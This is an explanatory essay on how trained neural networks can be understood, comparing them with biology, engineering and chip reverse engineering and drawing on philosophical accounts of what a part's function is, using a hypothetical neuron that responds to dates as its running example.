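# How to study built things that nobody designed in detail: trained neural networks between biology, engineering and reverse engineering

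## What is a built thing that nobody designed in detail?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through long chains of simple arithmetic. The input may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output a label or the next word of a reply. The output depends on the network's weights, which are fixed numbers that determine how strongly each quantity in the chain affects the next. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of weights. An automatic search called training, rather than a programmer, sets their values and produces a trained network.

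People can copy, run and sell a trained neural network without having written its inner workings. Three practices can help people understand it. Biologists study organisms, engineers make devices that have to work, and reverse engineers recover a design from a finished thing, such as an undocumented chip or an old payroll program. Each practice rests on assumptions about where its objects come from, so it matters what sort of object a trained network is.

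### How training sets the weights

The smallest useful example is one artificial neuron with two weights. The neuron multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

(In a real network, the neuron would then pass this sum through a simple nonlinear function.) Suppose the training data contain a single example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a correct answer of 4, and both weights start at 1. The output is 1×1 + 1×2 = 3, which is one too low. A common measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss, is the square of the error, here (3 − 4)² = 1.

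The next step is to work out how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. For a squared error, this slope is twice the error times the weight's input, which gives 2×(−1)×1 = −2 for the first weight and 2×(−1)×2 = −4 for the second. Together, the two slopes are called the gradient. Both are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss. The learning rule subtracts from each weight its slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.05, the first weight goes from 1 to 1.1 and the second from 1 to 1.2. The neuron's output is now 1.1 + 2.4 = 3.5, and the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

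After more steps of the same kind, the weights settle at 1.2 and 1.4, where the output is 4. Nobody chose those two numbers. Weights of 4 and 0, or 0 and 2, would fit the example equally well. The search ended at 1.2 and 1.4 because it started at 1 and 1. If it had started at 3 and 0, it would have ended at 3.2 and 0.4.

A large network repeats this step with billions of weights and a vast number of examples. Its neurons are arranged in layers. For a given input, each neuron computes a number, called its activation, which feeds into the neurons of the next layer. In the small example, 3 and 3.5 are activations, and 1.1 and 1.2 are weights.

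What people do specify is a training recipe. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide it into four parts: an architecture (how the arithmetic fits together), data, a task with a measurable objective, and a learning rule. They write a typical rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights, t for the step, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. The rule comes with a way to draw random starting values. For a language model the first objective is to predict upcoming words. Developers then add what the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, describes as extensive "post-training": they teach the model to follow instructions, give it human feedback and reward it for working through hard problems step by step. These too are parts of the recipe. Developers choose the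 examples and the rewards, and the search still chooses the weights.

Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about this process is hidden, since a researcher with access can record every weight, activation and gradient. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls these systems opaque in a way that ordinary software is not. The two descriptions are compatible, because anyone with the file can read the numbers, but reading them does not reveal what they jointly compute. Trott places the gap in understanding at a middle level. Researchers know roughly what each type of component is for, and they know the exact multiplications, but they can learn which behaviour a particular component serves only through experiments.

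### Human action without human design

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson described a wider class of such things in 1767. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, he wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". For example, the first person to claim a field and promise it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law.

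Two centuries later, the economist Friedrich Hayek took Ferguson's phrase as the title of an essay, first published in French in 1967 and reprinted in Spanish as *Los resultados de la acción del hombre* (2016). He argued that the old Greek division of all phenomena into natural and artificial treats two separate questions as one: whether a thing arose without human action, and whether it arose without human design. Things that people cause but do not plan are artificial by the first test and natural by the second, so Hayek gave them their own category. In a later chapter, *Reason and Evolution*, he added that this third category needed its own body of theory, and that the theoretical social sciences developed to provide it.

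A language is a built thing that nobody designed in detail, since no committee drew up its grammar. A dairy cow is another, because its breeders chose which animals should mate but not the anatomy of the udder. So is a bank's software after forty years of patches, because nobody chose its overall arrangement, even though each line was written for a reason.

Trained networks fit the class a little awkwardly. Hayek's orders arise from many people pursuing separate ends, whereas a team trains a network by choosing an explicit objective and running a search to optimize it. Training is more like breeding than like the way speakers shape a language, but a breeder must wait for useful variation to appear, while the gradient gives a direction of improvement for every weight at once.

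Hayek also argued that evolutionary theory can yield only "explanations of the principle", because the outcome depends on more particular facts than anyone could ever know. Amodei similarly compares trained networks to economies, snowflakes and human brain development, which people understand in principle but not in detail. Hayek's limit may not apply to trained networks, though, because his argument concerned facts that nobody can collect, and the facts about a network are stored on a disk.

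Being designed in detail is also a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* calls the unintendedness of social outcomes a continuum, and the same holds for machines. A thing is designed in detail to the extent that someone chose each part and its arrangement for a reason they could state. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, is near the fully designed end. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Deep Blue's engineers could have told you exactly what every number in it meant. They still could not foresee its moves without running it. The old banking software is somewhere in the middle, and electronic circuits that researchers evolved by automatic selection are further toward the other end.

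A single trained network covers much of this range. Engineers chose the number of layers and how they connect, and can usually explain why. They chose the data in bulk, without reading most of it, and did not choose any of the final weights.

### "Grown, not built"

People who work on these systems often sum this up in a slogan. Amodei credits Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, with the remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis, but cannot dictate the plant's exact shape. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer "grown rather than crafted", and in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they infer from it that minds made this way will tend to pursue strange ends that nobody intended.

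The slogan is a quick answer to how people can make something they do not understand. Trott has used it himself, but objects that it does not convey what people fail to understand, or why. He suggests saying instead that the engineers know what they trained the network to do and how they trained it, but do not always know why it ends up doing other things as well, or how it does them.

The image of growth also leaves out the labour involved. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out, in *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, that a newcomer who tried gradient descent from a simple description would soon run into errors, and that the insights behind a working version can take decades to find. The image leaves out how much researchers can observe, too. They can read off the complete state of a network, stop it, copy it and run it again, which no botanist can do with a living plant.

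The slogan also leaves out what the network grows on, an objection Clara Collier makes to Yudkowsky and Soares in her review *More Was Possible* (2025). The most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, which carries human values and habits of thought, so the fact that they are grown may count against the prediction of alien motives. She has a point about the inference, whatever one thinks of the danger, because we cannot infer what filled in the details from the fact that the makers left them open.

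Amodei's claim that our lack of understanding of trained neural networks is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is too strong as it stands. Farmers bred animals for millennia without genetics, and, as Simon and colleagues point out, steam engines ran before there was a science of heat to explain them. But it does seem new to have a complete list of a machine's parts and so little idea of what most of them do.

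### What biologists, engineers and reverse engineers assume

Biologists study an unfamiliar organ by watching it, damaging it to see what fails, comparing species and investigating its ancestry. They don't assume that anyone designed it for a purpose, or that it divides neatly into parts with one job each. Some AI researchers now describe their work in these terms, especially in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the parts and computations inside it. Futurism quotes the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson as saying, "This is very much a biological type of analysis." TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes the approach as mapping a model's functional regions without assuming a tidy logic underneath. The assumption that there was no designer is cautious, but it is only half true of a trained network, because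 no one designed the network's insides but people did write down its objective, and biologists have no such record for an organism.

Engineering assumes that someone has stated what a device is for and how far it may deviate from that. Mao and Hong (2025), in *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, define quality as the degree to which a product conforms to its specified requirements. Each input has an expected output, and the gap between expected and actual output behaves like a random quantity that engineers can measure and keep within bounds. Mao and Hong argue that this approach fails for generative AI because, for most real inputs, nobody can say in advance what the expected output is. For example, a question about how to fix a broken lamp has many acceptable answers. Their argument is weaker for narrow uses, such as a network that reads postcodes. Each envelope has one right answer, so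 an engineer can set a permitted error rate and test for it without knowing anything about the weights.

Reverse engineering assumes there is a design to find. Somebody put each part of a chip there for a reason, and a parts list or source code once existed that the recovered description can match. So if a gear seems to do nothing, the investigator has probably missed something, since a competent maker would have left out a useless gear. A trained network has no such design to recover. Training may still produce orderly parts, and looking for them may be worthwhile, but investigators have to show that they exist rather than assume it. People who expect a designer tend to find one. Ferguson wrote that later ages admired Romulus and Lycurgus as the planners of Rome and Sparta, when those constitutions probably grew out of practices already in use.

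### Five kinds of understanding

To say that someone "understands" a machine can mean several things. A car shows the differences.

| Kind | Question | With a car | With a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will it do? | A driver knows how it brakes on a wet road | A user can tell which questions it will get wrong |
| Control | How can one change what it does? | A mechanic repairs the brakes | A developer removes a bad habit by further training |
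| Mechanism | Which parts do what? | A teacher explains the gears | A researcher finds the components that carry out a calculation |
| Origin | Why did it come out this way? | An investigator traces a bad weld to the factory | A researcher traces a habit to the training data |
| Assurance | What will it not do, and how sure can one be? | An inspector certifies it as safe within stated limits | An auditor puts a bound on how often it will do harm |

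A person can predict how a thing will behave without being able to explain how it works. Most drivers predict their cars very well but could not explain the differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An explanation also has to be at the right level. Yudkowsky and Soares remark in their supplement that someone who asks how a differential works does not want an answer about quantum fields, even though the physics is correct.

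People who disagree about whether anyone understands neural networks often have different kinds of understanding in mind. An anonymous reviewer once told Trott that researchers already know, more or less, how language models work, so further study of their mechanisms was unnecessary. The reviewer was right if "how they work" means the training recipe and the arithmetic. Trott replied by imagining a contraption of cogs and levers. Its makers adjust it until it gives off the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it has also learned to drive. They know everything about how they adjusted it, but not why it learned to drive as a result (a question of origin) or which cogs steer it (a question of mechanism).

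*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the field mostly examines finished language models and pays too little attention to their origin. It describes a model as a snapshot of a process that data, objectives and optimization shape over time. It proposes that researchers first forecast outcomes from early signs in training, then intervene when training goes wrong, and finally develop training procedures that guarantee chosen properties.

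Assurance is the most demanding of the five, because it concerns cases that nobody has tried. Developers put safeguards on language models, and users find "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass them. Amodei writes that experiment is the only way to discover that a jailbreak exists. A developer can therefore block every known jailbreak and still not know how many remain.

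## Can a part have a function if no designer gave it one?

People explain machines by saying what the parts are for. The float in a cistern, for example, is for closing the valve when the tank is full. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks may likewise say that a certain neuron is for recognising dates. An engineer intended the float to do its job, but nobody intended the neuron to do anything, so it is unclear what would make the claim about the neuron true or false. Philosophers of technology have long argued about a closely related problem, because many ordinary things also do jobs that no maker gave them.

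### What counts as an artifact

Philosophers usually define an artifact as an object that someone makes intentionally for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* splits this into three conditions: someone produces the object intentionally, modifies some material in doing so, and has a further purpose for it. The shavings left from carving a spoon aren't artifacts, because the carver didn't intend to produce them. A stick you throw for your dog isn't one, because you haven't modified it. If you idly tear up a piece of paper before throwing it away, the scraps aren't artifacts either, because you had no further purpose for them.

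Each condition is a matter of degree. People who walk every day from the kitchen to the vegetable garden wear a path without meaning to, and it may be identical to one that somebody made deliberately. The anthropologist Dan Sperber adds the example of the seedless grape, which has a cultural function, to feed people, and a biological one, to get people to propagate the vine. It performs each function by performing the other. Sperber concluded that the social sciences could do without "artifact" as a technical term.

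In *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence* (2021), the philosopher Tim Juvshik argues that something is an artifact of a given kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make a thing of that kind. Where this intention seems to be missing, he attributes it to someone else. Spencer Silver tried to make a strong industrial adhesive and got a weak one. About ten years later, Art Fry thought of putting it on the back of paper, and Juvshik credits the creation of the Post-it note to Fry's intention. In an automated frozen yogurt factory, the intention belongs to the people who built the factory. If a worker assembles carabiners all day without knowing what a carabiner is, the intention belongs to the designer.

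In a footnote, Juvshik considers a learning algorithm that teaches itself to make frozen yogurt. He suggests that the product may become frozen yogurt only when people adopt it as such, or that the programmer may resemble an inventor who relies on a chancy process. Either answer works well for a trained network as a whole, because its developers set out to make a language model and ran a process they expected to produce one, but both work badly for its parts. Nobody set out to make a date neuron, and usually nobody has adopted it for a use since, so Juvshik has nobody to credit with the intention. The neuron is more like the garden path, which came about through use and is useful even though nobody intended it.

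### Makers can be wrong about what they made

Even when an object has a maker, the maker's intentions may not determine its function. The philosopher A. W. Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that it would take something like magic for a person's goals to pass into an inanimate object. Accidents also play a large part in invention. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. Thomas Edison saw the phonograph mainly as a machine for dictation and similar work, and he resisted its use for music for years.

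In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Kathrin Koslicki (2023) imagines that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing. If makers' intentions decide what a thing is, every telephone is still a hearing aid, which is hard to believe. A maker's intention can also fail to create the intended thing. Someone who hangs a pen by the window and declares it a thermometer has not made even a bad thermometer. She thinks that theories based on makers and theories based on users both give too much weight to people's attitudes and too little to the object.

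Eaton and Juvshik disagree less than they seem to. Juvshik's thesis is about what kind of thing an object is, and he claims only that makers start out better placed than others to know this. Eaton accepts that makers are often reliable guides to function, though they can be mistaken. On both views, a maker's word is good evidence, but other evidence can overturn it. A network's developers can give such evidence about the layers they specified, but not about an individual neuron within a layer.

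### Intended, selected and causal-role function

Three accounts of function have come out of these arguments. They differ over which facts make it true that a thing is for something.

A thing's intended function is what its maker meant it to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander holds that an object has such a function if a designer believes or hopes it will have some effect and chooses it for that purpose. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas have a more demanding account based on a "use plan", a series of actions for reaching a goal with the object, such as filling a kettle, switching it on, waiting and pouring. Designers work out the plan and pass it on to users, and they need reasons, based on the object's physical make-up, to think it will work.

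A part's selected function depends on its history. On Ruth Millikan's account, a thing's proper function is the effect for which its ancestors were reproduced. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their proper function because it explains why hearts were reproduced. Eaton applies this account to tools. The table fork developed gradually from two-pronged carving and serving forks, as people kept copying the versions that were best at getting food to the mouth. Selected functions can also change while the object stays the same. Breeders first favoured the Basset Hound's long ears because they trapped scent, and now keep them because buyers find them cute.

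On Robert Cummins's account, a part's causal-role function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history or anyone's intentions. Stating such a function requires naming both the system and the capacity.

Beth Preston thinks we need more than one account of function. A plate has the proper function of holding food, and it may also serve as a saucer under a potted plant. She explains the first function with Millikan's account and the second with Cummins's. She doesn't think intentions determine functions on their own, because people can form the intention to make or use a plate only in a culture that already has plates.

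### A neuron that responds to dates

A hypothetical neuron in a language model has a high activation whenever the text contains a date such as "14 March 1879". Its activation is also high on fractions such as "3/4", but near zero on almost everything else. When researchers silence the neuron, the model makes more mistakes in completing years.

If function comes from intention, this neuron has no function. The developers intended the network to predict text but had no plan for this neuron. The use plan for a chatbot is to type a question and read the reply, and neither step involves the neuron. If a company wired an alarm to the neuron to flag documents containing dates, the neuron would gain a use plan, and so a function, although nothing inside the network had changed.

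Causal-role functions are easy to find. The neuron's function is to signal that a date is under way, relative to the network's capacity to complete dates. The same neuron may also have the function of helping to supply a year, relative to the network's capacity to make up convincing references to nonexistent books. The two claims are compatible because they concern different capacities.

The idea of selected function is harder to apply to trained networks, because Millikan's basic account requires ancestors and copying. The usual form of training has neither, since it adjusts a single set of weights and doesn't maintain a population of competing neurons.

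A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The shade has no history of selection, but Millikan still counts camouflage as its function, because the mechanism that changes the skin's colour has the function of matching the surroundings. She calls this a derived proper function. Similarly, people keep using the learning rule because it produces weights that lower the loss, so the weights it produces have the derived function of lowering the loss. A neuron can thus get a function from the process that made it, even if nobody designed the neuron.

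But every weight in the network has that same function. To get from "lowering the loss" to "handling dates", one has to look at which examples did the work. In plain gradient descent the loss is an average over N training examples, so the change in a weight w at one step is a sum of separate pushes, one from each example:

Δw = −(η/N) × (∂L₁/∂w + ∂L₂/∂w + … + ∂L_N/∂w)

Here η is the learning rate and L₁ is the loss on example 1. Suppose that passages with dates contributed most of the changes that brought the neuron's weights to their present values, and passages with fractions contributed very little. Then there is a good case that training selected the neuron for dates and that its response to fractions is a by-product, like the shavings. We might equally find from the record that fractions contributed most of the changes and dates very little.

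Sometimes a function belongs to several parts together, and no single part has a function of its own. In the two-weight example of the previous section, training selected only for the sum w₁ + 2w₂, and the starting values determined which pair of weights produced it, so neither weight has a separate function. In a large network, many neurons may likewise share a function, with chance determining how it is divided among them.

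| Account | What the date neuron is for | What would show it | Can the neuron malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Nothing, until someone adopts it for a use | Plans, documents, testimony | Only relative to that use |
| Selected | The effect on the loss that shaped its weights | The record of training | Yes |
| Causal-role | Its contribution to a capacity that the investigator names | Experiments on the finished network | Only if a standard comes from elsewhere |

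### When a part fails

Eaton argues that any good account of function must distinguish things that fail at their function, such as a spoon with a hole in it, from things that never had that function, such as a stone that holds no soup. It must also allow that a fire extinguisher is for putting out fires even if it never does so, and that a belt buckle does not gain the function of stopping bullets by happening to stop one. Counting what people usually do with an object does not identify its function. She cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together and three in ten got lost.

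Causal roles do not supply the missing standard either. Eaton borrows a case from Larry Wright in which a small nut comes loose in an engine, falls under the valve-adjustment screw and happens to correct a badly adjusted valve. The nut now contributes to the running of the engine, so on the causal-role account it has the function of adjusting the valve, but that is not what it is for. The account also implies that a part loses its function when it breaks and stops contributing, so the part can't be said to have failed at that function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse accepts this and says that a broken artifact has no function until somebody repairs it, but Eaton asks what "repair" could then mean.

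Suppose developers round off the network's weights to save memory, and the date neuron stops responding to dates in March. If its selected function is to handle dates, this is a malfunction, because it no longer does what training shaped it to do. But a wrong output is poor evidence of a faulty part. If the neuron has never responded to dates from a calendar that was missing from the training data, the network will get those dates wrong, but it is doubtful that the neuron is broken, since training never fitted it for that job. In the case of the made-up references, the neuron may be working perfectly while the network does something its developers never wanted.

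Krist Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, describes a standard view on which norms apply only to human agents. If that view is right, a neuron cannot literally fail to do what it ought to do, and "this neuron malfunctions" can only be shorthand for a claim about people. Vaesen rejects the view and argues that normative statements about artifacts are a kind of their own. Eaton's account needs only a weaker notion of a norm. Following Millikan, she treats a norm as any measure from which actual performance can depart, with no blame implied.

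Selected function also supports predictions, an advantage that Millikan raised against the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If an organism had come to behave rationally by pure accident, she wrote, we would be foolish to expect it to go on doing so. We have more reason to expect a disposition to continue when something shaped it for the job. Similarly, if we know that training fitted a neuron to dates, we have some reason to expect it to respond to untested dates, at least those that resemble the training data. Observing a neuron's causal role in a hundred tests gives us less reason, because the role might be as accidental as the nut's.

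### Reading a machine without asking its maker

Investigators often have neither the maker's word nor a record of origins. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that they can still work out what a thing is for by asking what it would be good at. The Antikythera mechanism, a mass of bronze gears that divers found in an ancient Greek shipwreck in 1900, was almost certainly a model of the heavens. For Dennett, the proof is that it would have been a good one, because the periods of its wheels fit what the Greeks knew about the motions of the planets. Poor performance counts as evidence too. The historian Eugène Viollet-le-Duc thought that the cerce, a device medieval masons used to build vaults, was a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen replied that it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults do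 not have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template.

Dennett calls the inventor "just another user", who knows more than most about the device but does not have the final say on what it is for. He interprets organisms the same way. A biologist who wonders why a bird lays four eggs begins by supposing that four is better than three or five, then works out what would have to be true about food and survival. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had objected that one can always invent such a story. Dennett agrees that a plausible story proves nothing, but says it leads to predictions elsewhere, and that the biologist learns most when one of them fails. He also considers a robot whose design has changed in response to its environment, in ways its makers did not foresee and can no longer decipher. He thinks the makers' opinions about its inner states would be useful evidence, but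 that an outsider might interpret the robot better. He concludes that there need not be one right answer to what a thing is for.

Reasoning from what works best can help with the date neuron. A date detector that also responds to "3/4" is a poor date detector, so perhaps the neuron has a different job, such as spotting numbers that belong together. If so, it should also respond to football scores, which is easy to test. The danger is that an investigator can keep redefining the job until the neuron does it perfectly.

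Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen criticized Dennett's view in 2008, drawing on psychology and archaeology. León and Lawler (2019) describe the evidence in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*. In an experiment by Deborah Kelemen, participants heard about a man who built a device to stretch his shrunken clothes and then gave it to a friend, who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most said that the device was for stretching clothes. But in other experiments, when many people in the story adopted a new use for an object, participants tended to say that the object was for the new use. Psychologists on both sides still agree that the maker's intention matters to some extent.

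Some ancient Mesopotamian jars, sometimes called the Baghdad batteries, contain iron and copper and could work as electric cells. By Dennett's reasoning, they should be batteries. A rival view is that they held sacred scrolls. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) reports Vaesen and van Amerongen's explanation of the metals on that view, which is that the makers believed iron and copper protected the scrolls from divine terror. We could not discover that belief just by considering what the jars do well.

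León and Lawler defend Dennett. They argue that he never offered a rule for archaeologists, who study what people in the past did with their things. When he speaks of a designer's reasons, he means a hypothetical designer, and imagining one can be useful even if none existed. They concede that his view may commit him to saying that the jars were in some sense batteries, although nobody knew it, and they regard this as a weakness. The defence works for Dennett's theory, but investigators still face the practical problem that an object can be well suited to something it never did.

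The way the battery hypothesis failed is useful for studying trained networks. According to León and Lawler, some proposed uses needed equipment that nobody had found, and for others chemical analysis showed that the reaction had never happened. A hypothesis about what a neuron does can fail in both ways. The neuron's activation may track dates very accurately while no later part of the network uses the signal, and only an experiment on the rest of the network will reveal this. León and Lawler also retell Dennett's example of Martians who examine an electronic typewriter and find a complete computer chip inside. The chip could do far more than run a typewriter, but the makers used it because it was cheaper than designing a simpler one, so the Martians would misjudge its function unless they knew the prices.

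### Design with and without a designer

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to it (the physical stance), assume that its parts have functions and perform them well (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Vermaas and colleagues think he conflated two versions of the design stance. He sometimes dismisses designers as irrelevant, and at other times describes reverse engineering as recovering the original engineers' reasons.

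They therefore propose two design stances. In the intentional designer stance, the investigator assumes that a rational designer gave the parts their functions. In the teleological design stance, the investigator assigns functions relative to their own goals and assumes nothing about a designer. Engineers already use both. After a gas explosion, for example, they may take the teleological stance and report that a light switch functioned as a detonator because it gave off the spark, without implying that anyone designed it to do so.

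For a trained network, the intentional designer stance suits what the developers specified, such as the number of layers and the connections between them. Only the teleological stance is available for the date neuron. That stance is respectable, but if functions depend on the investigator's goals, so does malfunction. Vermaas and colleagues admit that their proposal does not remove a difficulty Lynne Rudder Baker raised in 1987. If malfunction depends on somebody's intentions, it is hard to see how an evolved organ could malfunction, but if it doesn't, organs and machines seem to need separate treatment. Selected function offers a way to avoid this difficulty, because a history of selection can set the standard for how a heart, a fork or, if the idea is stretched somewhat, a neuron should work.

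### Physics, chemistry and arithmetic

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, explained in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) why a complete physical description does not settle what a part is for. He argued that a full physical and chemical map of a clock would not be enough for us to recognize it as a clock. We would also need to know its operational principle, meaning how its parts work together to achieve a purpose, and physics and chemistry include neither purposes nor success at achieving them. Those sciences can explain why a clock stopped, but only someone who already knows what clocks are for can see the stopping as a failure.

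Eaton makes a similar point with a Martian archaeologist who studies the remains of a dead Earth. With a microscope, she can establish that an object was never a pair of trousers or a tyre, but not what it was.

Weights and activations are to a trained network roughly what physics and chemistry are to the clock. A complete record of them would not label any part "date". Researchers are better off than the Martian because they know the objective that guided training, often have a good idea of the kind of text involved, and can run the network on any input they like. Polanyi's argument allows them to find out what a part does, but it requires them to bring in a capacity or a purpose from outside the arithmetic and say which one they have chosen.

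An operational principle, such as how a clock's pendulum governs its wheels, is also hard to state for a whole network. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Andrea Ferrario (2025) replaces it with trustworthiness, meaning a set of capabilities that the system has to maintain, and classifies AI systems by this together with their technical function, such as predicting credit risk. On this account, a system can remain the same system when retraining changes all its weights. The date neuron might not survive the retraining, so what we learn about its function in one set of weights may not hold for the next version.

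### Which claims survive

Two kinds of claim about a neuron's function need no designer. The claim that a neuron helps the network complete years is about its causal role, and an experiment can refute it. The claim that training shaped the neuron to handle dates is about its history, and tests on the finished network can at most make it plausible. We can call the neuron broken only if training shaped it for a task or somebody has actually given it a use.

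A trained network can contain neurons that have no function, so a reverse engineer cannot assume that every part is for something. A clockmaker has to cut and fit each gear, but adding a neuron to a network takes almost no work. If no training example ever changed a neuron's weights, they still have their random initial values, and the neuron has no function.

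## How is a chip's design recovered from the silicon?

Computer chips are nearly the opposite of trained networks, because engineers decided what each unit of a chip should do. When the drawings are lost or secret, people can often recover much of the design from the chip itself. They do this to replace obsolete parts in airliners and nuclear reactors, to find patent infringements, to check that a factory has added nothing harmful, and sometimes to break a security system.

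A chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, under layers of wiring. The analyst first tries to recover a netlist, which lists the components and the connections between them. Like a neural network's file of weights, a netlist is complete and exact but has no labels. A network's developers already have their file, but a chip analyst has to extract the netlist from a solid object.

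### From the package to the netlist

*The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (Torrance and James, 2009) describes how this worked at Chipworks, a Canadian company that analysed chips commercially. Technicians first removed the chip's package, a step called decapping, usually with an acid that dissolves plastic but leaves the silicon intact. Then they stripped the layers one at a time, keeping the surface flat. Chips combine so many metals and insulators that a laboratory needed more than a hundred recipes for stripping them. Before stripping an unfamiliar chip, the technicians cut through a spare sample to identify its layers.

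Engineers photographed each layer, using an electron microscope if the features were too small for an optical one. Software joined thousands of pictures into one image per layer and aligned the layers so that each vertical connection met the right wire above and below. The engineers then marked every wire and component, by hand or with image recognition. Ten or twenty years earlier, they had taped the photographs together and crawled over them on the floor.

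Specks of dust and faulty image recognition cause mistakes at this stage. Software can find many of these mistakes because they break rules that a working chip has to obey. If a wire connects to nothing at one end or an input has no source, the analyst has probably misread the image.

The Visual6502 project applied the same procedure to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple II and, in a variant, the Atari 2600 game console. The engineer who drew the chip's original schematic no longer knows where that drawing is, according to Archaeology Magazine. In 2009 Greg James, a graphics programmer, photographed the chip with its metal wiring, with the metal removed, and as bare silicon. He spent about two months trying to trace the shapes automatically, but correcting the results took more work than drawing the shapes by hand, according to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*. Drawing them by hand took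 him from 11 November to 12 December.

James, Silverman and Silverman then used simple geometry to derive the netlist. For example, there is a transistor wherever a control wire crosses a strip of conducting silicon, and the chip has 3,510 of them. In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010), they report only 8 errors among more than 20,000 components, all corrected during the drawing. By 26 December, a simulation built from the netlist was starting up properly. The following July, it drew the screen of *Space Invaders* when connected to a simulation of Atari's video chip.

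In the slides for their talk, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) point out that they built the simulation without knowing anything about the processor's instructions. It predicts the processor's behavior so well that neuroscientists later used it to test their own methods. But building it doesn't require knowing which transistors do the adding.

### From transistors to an adder

To understand the mechanism, analysts have to replace groups of components with descriptions of what they do. In circuits like the 6502's, a component called a load pulls an output wire weakly towards a high voltage, and transistors can pull it down to ground. Suppose a netlist contains these three components:

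- a load between the high-voltage supply and wire Q
- a transistor that joins Q to wire P when input A is high
- a transistor that joins P to ground when input B is high

Q goes low only when both transistors are on, which happens when A and B are both high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, this is a NAND gate ("not and"), whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Under the opposite convention, the same three components are a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Even to name this gate, the analyst has to know which voltage stands for 1, and that convention is not in the silicon.

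Suppose the analyst finds nine NAND gates with the following connections. The last column shows the values when A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0.

| Gate | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | A, B | 0 |
| n2 | A, n1 | 1 |
| n3 | B, n1 | 1 |
| n4 | n2, n3 | 0 |
| n5 | n4, C | 1 |
| n6 | n4, n5 | 1 |
| n7 | C, n5 | 1 |
| S | n6, n7 | 0 |
| K | n1, n5 | 1 |

K and S together form the binary number 10, which is two, the number of inputs that were 1. K and S give the number of 1s for all eight combinations of inputs, so the nine gates are a one-bit adder, with S as the sum and K as the carry. Connecting the K of one adder to the C of the next makes a chain that can add longer numbers.

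The analyst can now describe these 27 components as an "adder" without losing any information about their logical behaviour. The first four gates compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Analysts search for XOR patterns to find arithmetic.

### From gates to registers and units

Large netlists contain far too many gates to examine one by one. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) review 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describe how analysts divide up what the field calls a "sea of gates". One approach relies on gates having more connections inside a unit than between units. Another looks for registers, rows of one-bit memories that together hold a number. The bits of a number are usually processed in the same way and controlled by the same signals, so memories with similar surrounding circuitry probably belong to the same register.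 Memories that don't fit this pattern are more likely to be part of the control logic, which determines what the chip does next. Control logic also tends to form loops, because its next state depends on its current one.

Analysts then compare each group with known designs and test the match. Torrance and James describe a chip with 12,000 gates and built-in encryption. Their team recorded the working chip's signals before taking it apart. They annotated the whole chip twice and compared the results to catch errors. When they ran a simulation of the netlist on the recorded inputs, its outputs matched the real chip's.

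They still had to find out how the encryption worked. While organising the circuit, they noticed a 56-bit register, which matches the key length of DES, a published encryption standard. They watched the neighbouring wires in the simulation and saw the chip carry out standard DES.

### A cipher in the corner of a chip

Sometimes analysts need only a small part of a chip. The Mifare Classic is a chip used in plastic cards for public transport and door locks. Its maker had sold more than a billion of them and kept the cipher secret for 14 years. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Nohl, Evans and colleagues dissolved the cards in acetone, polished the chips down layer by layer and photographed them through an ordinary optical microscope.

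The chip has several thousand gates but only about 70 types of gate. Once the researchers had marked one example of a type, software found all the others, and searching the whole chip took less than ten minutes. They then worked out by hand what each type did.

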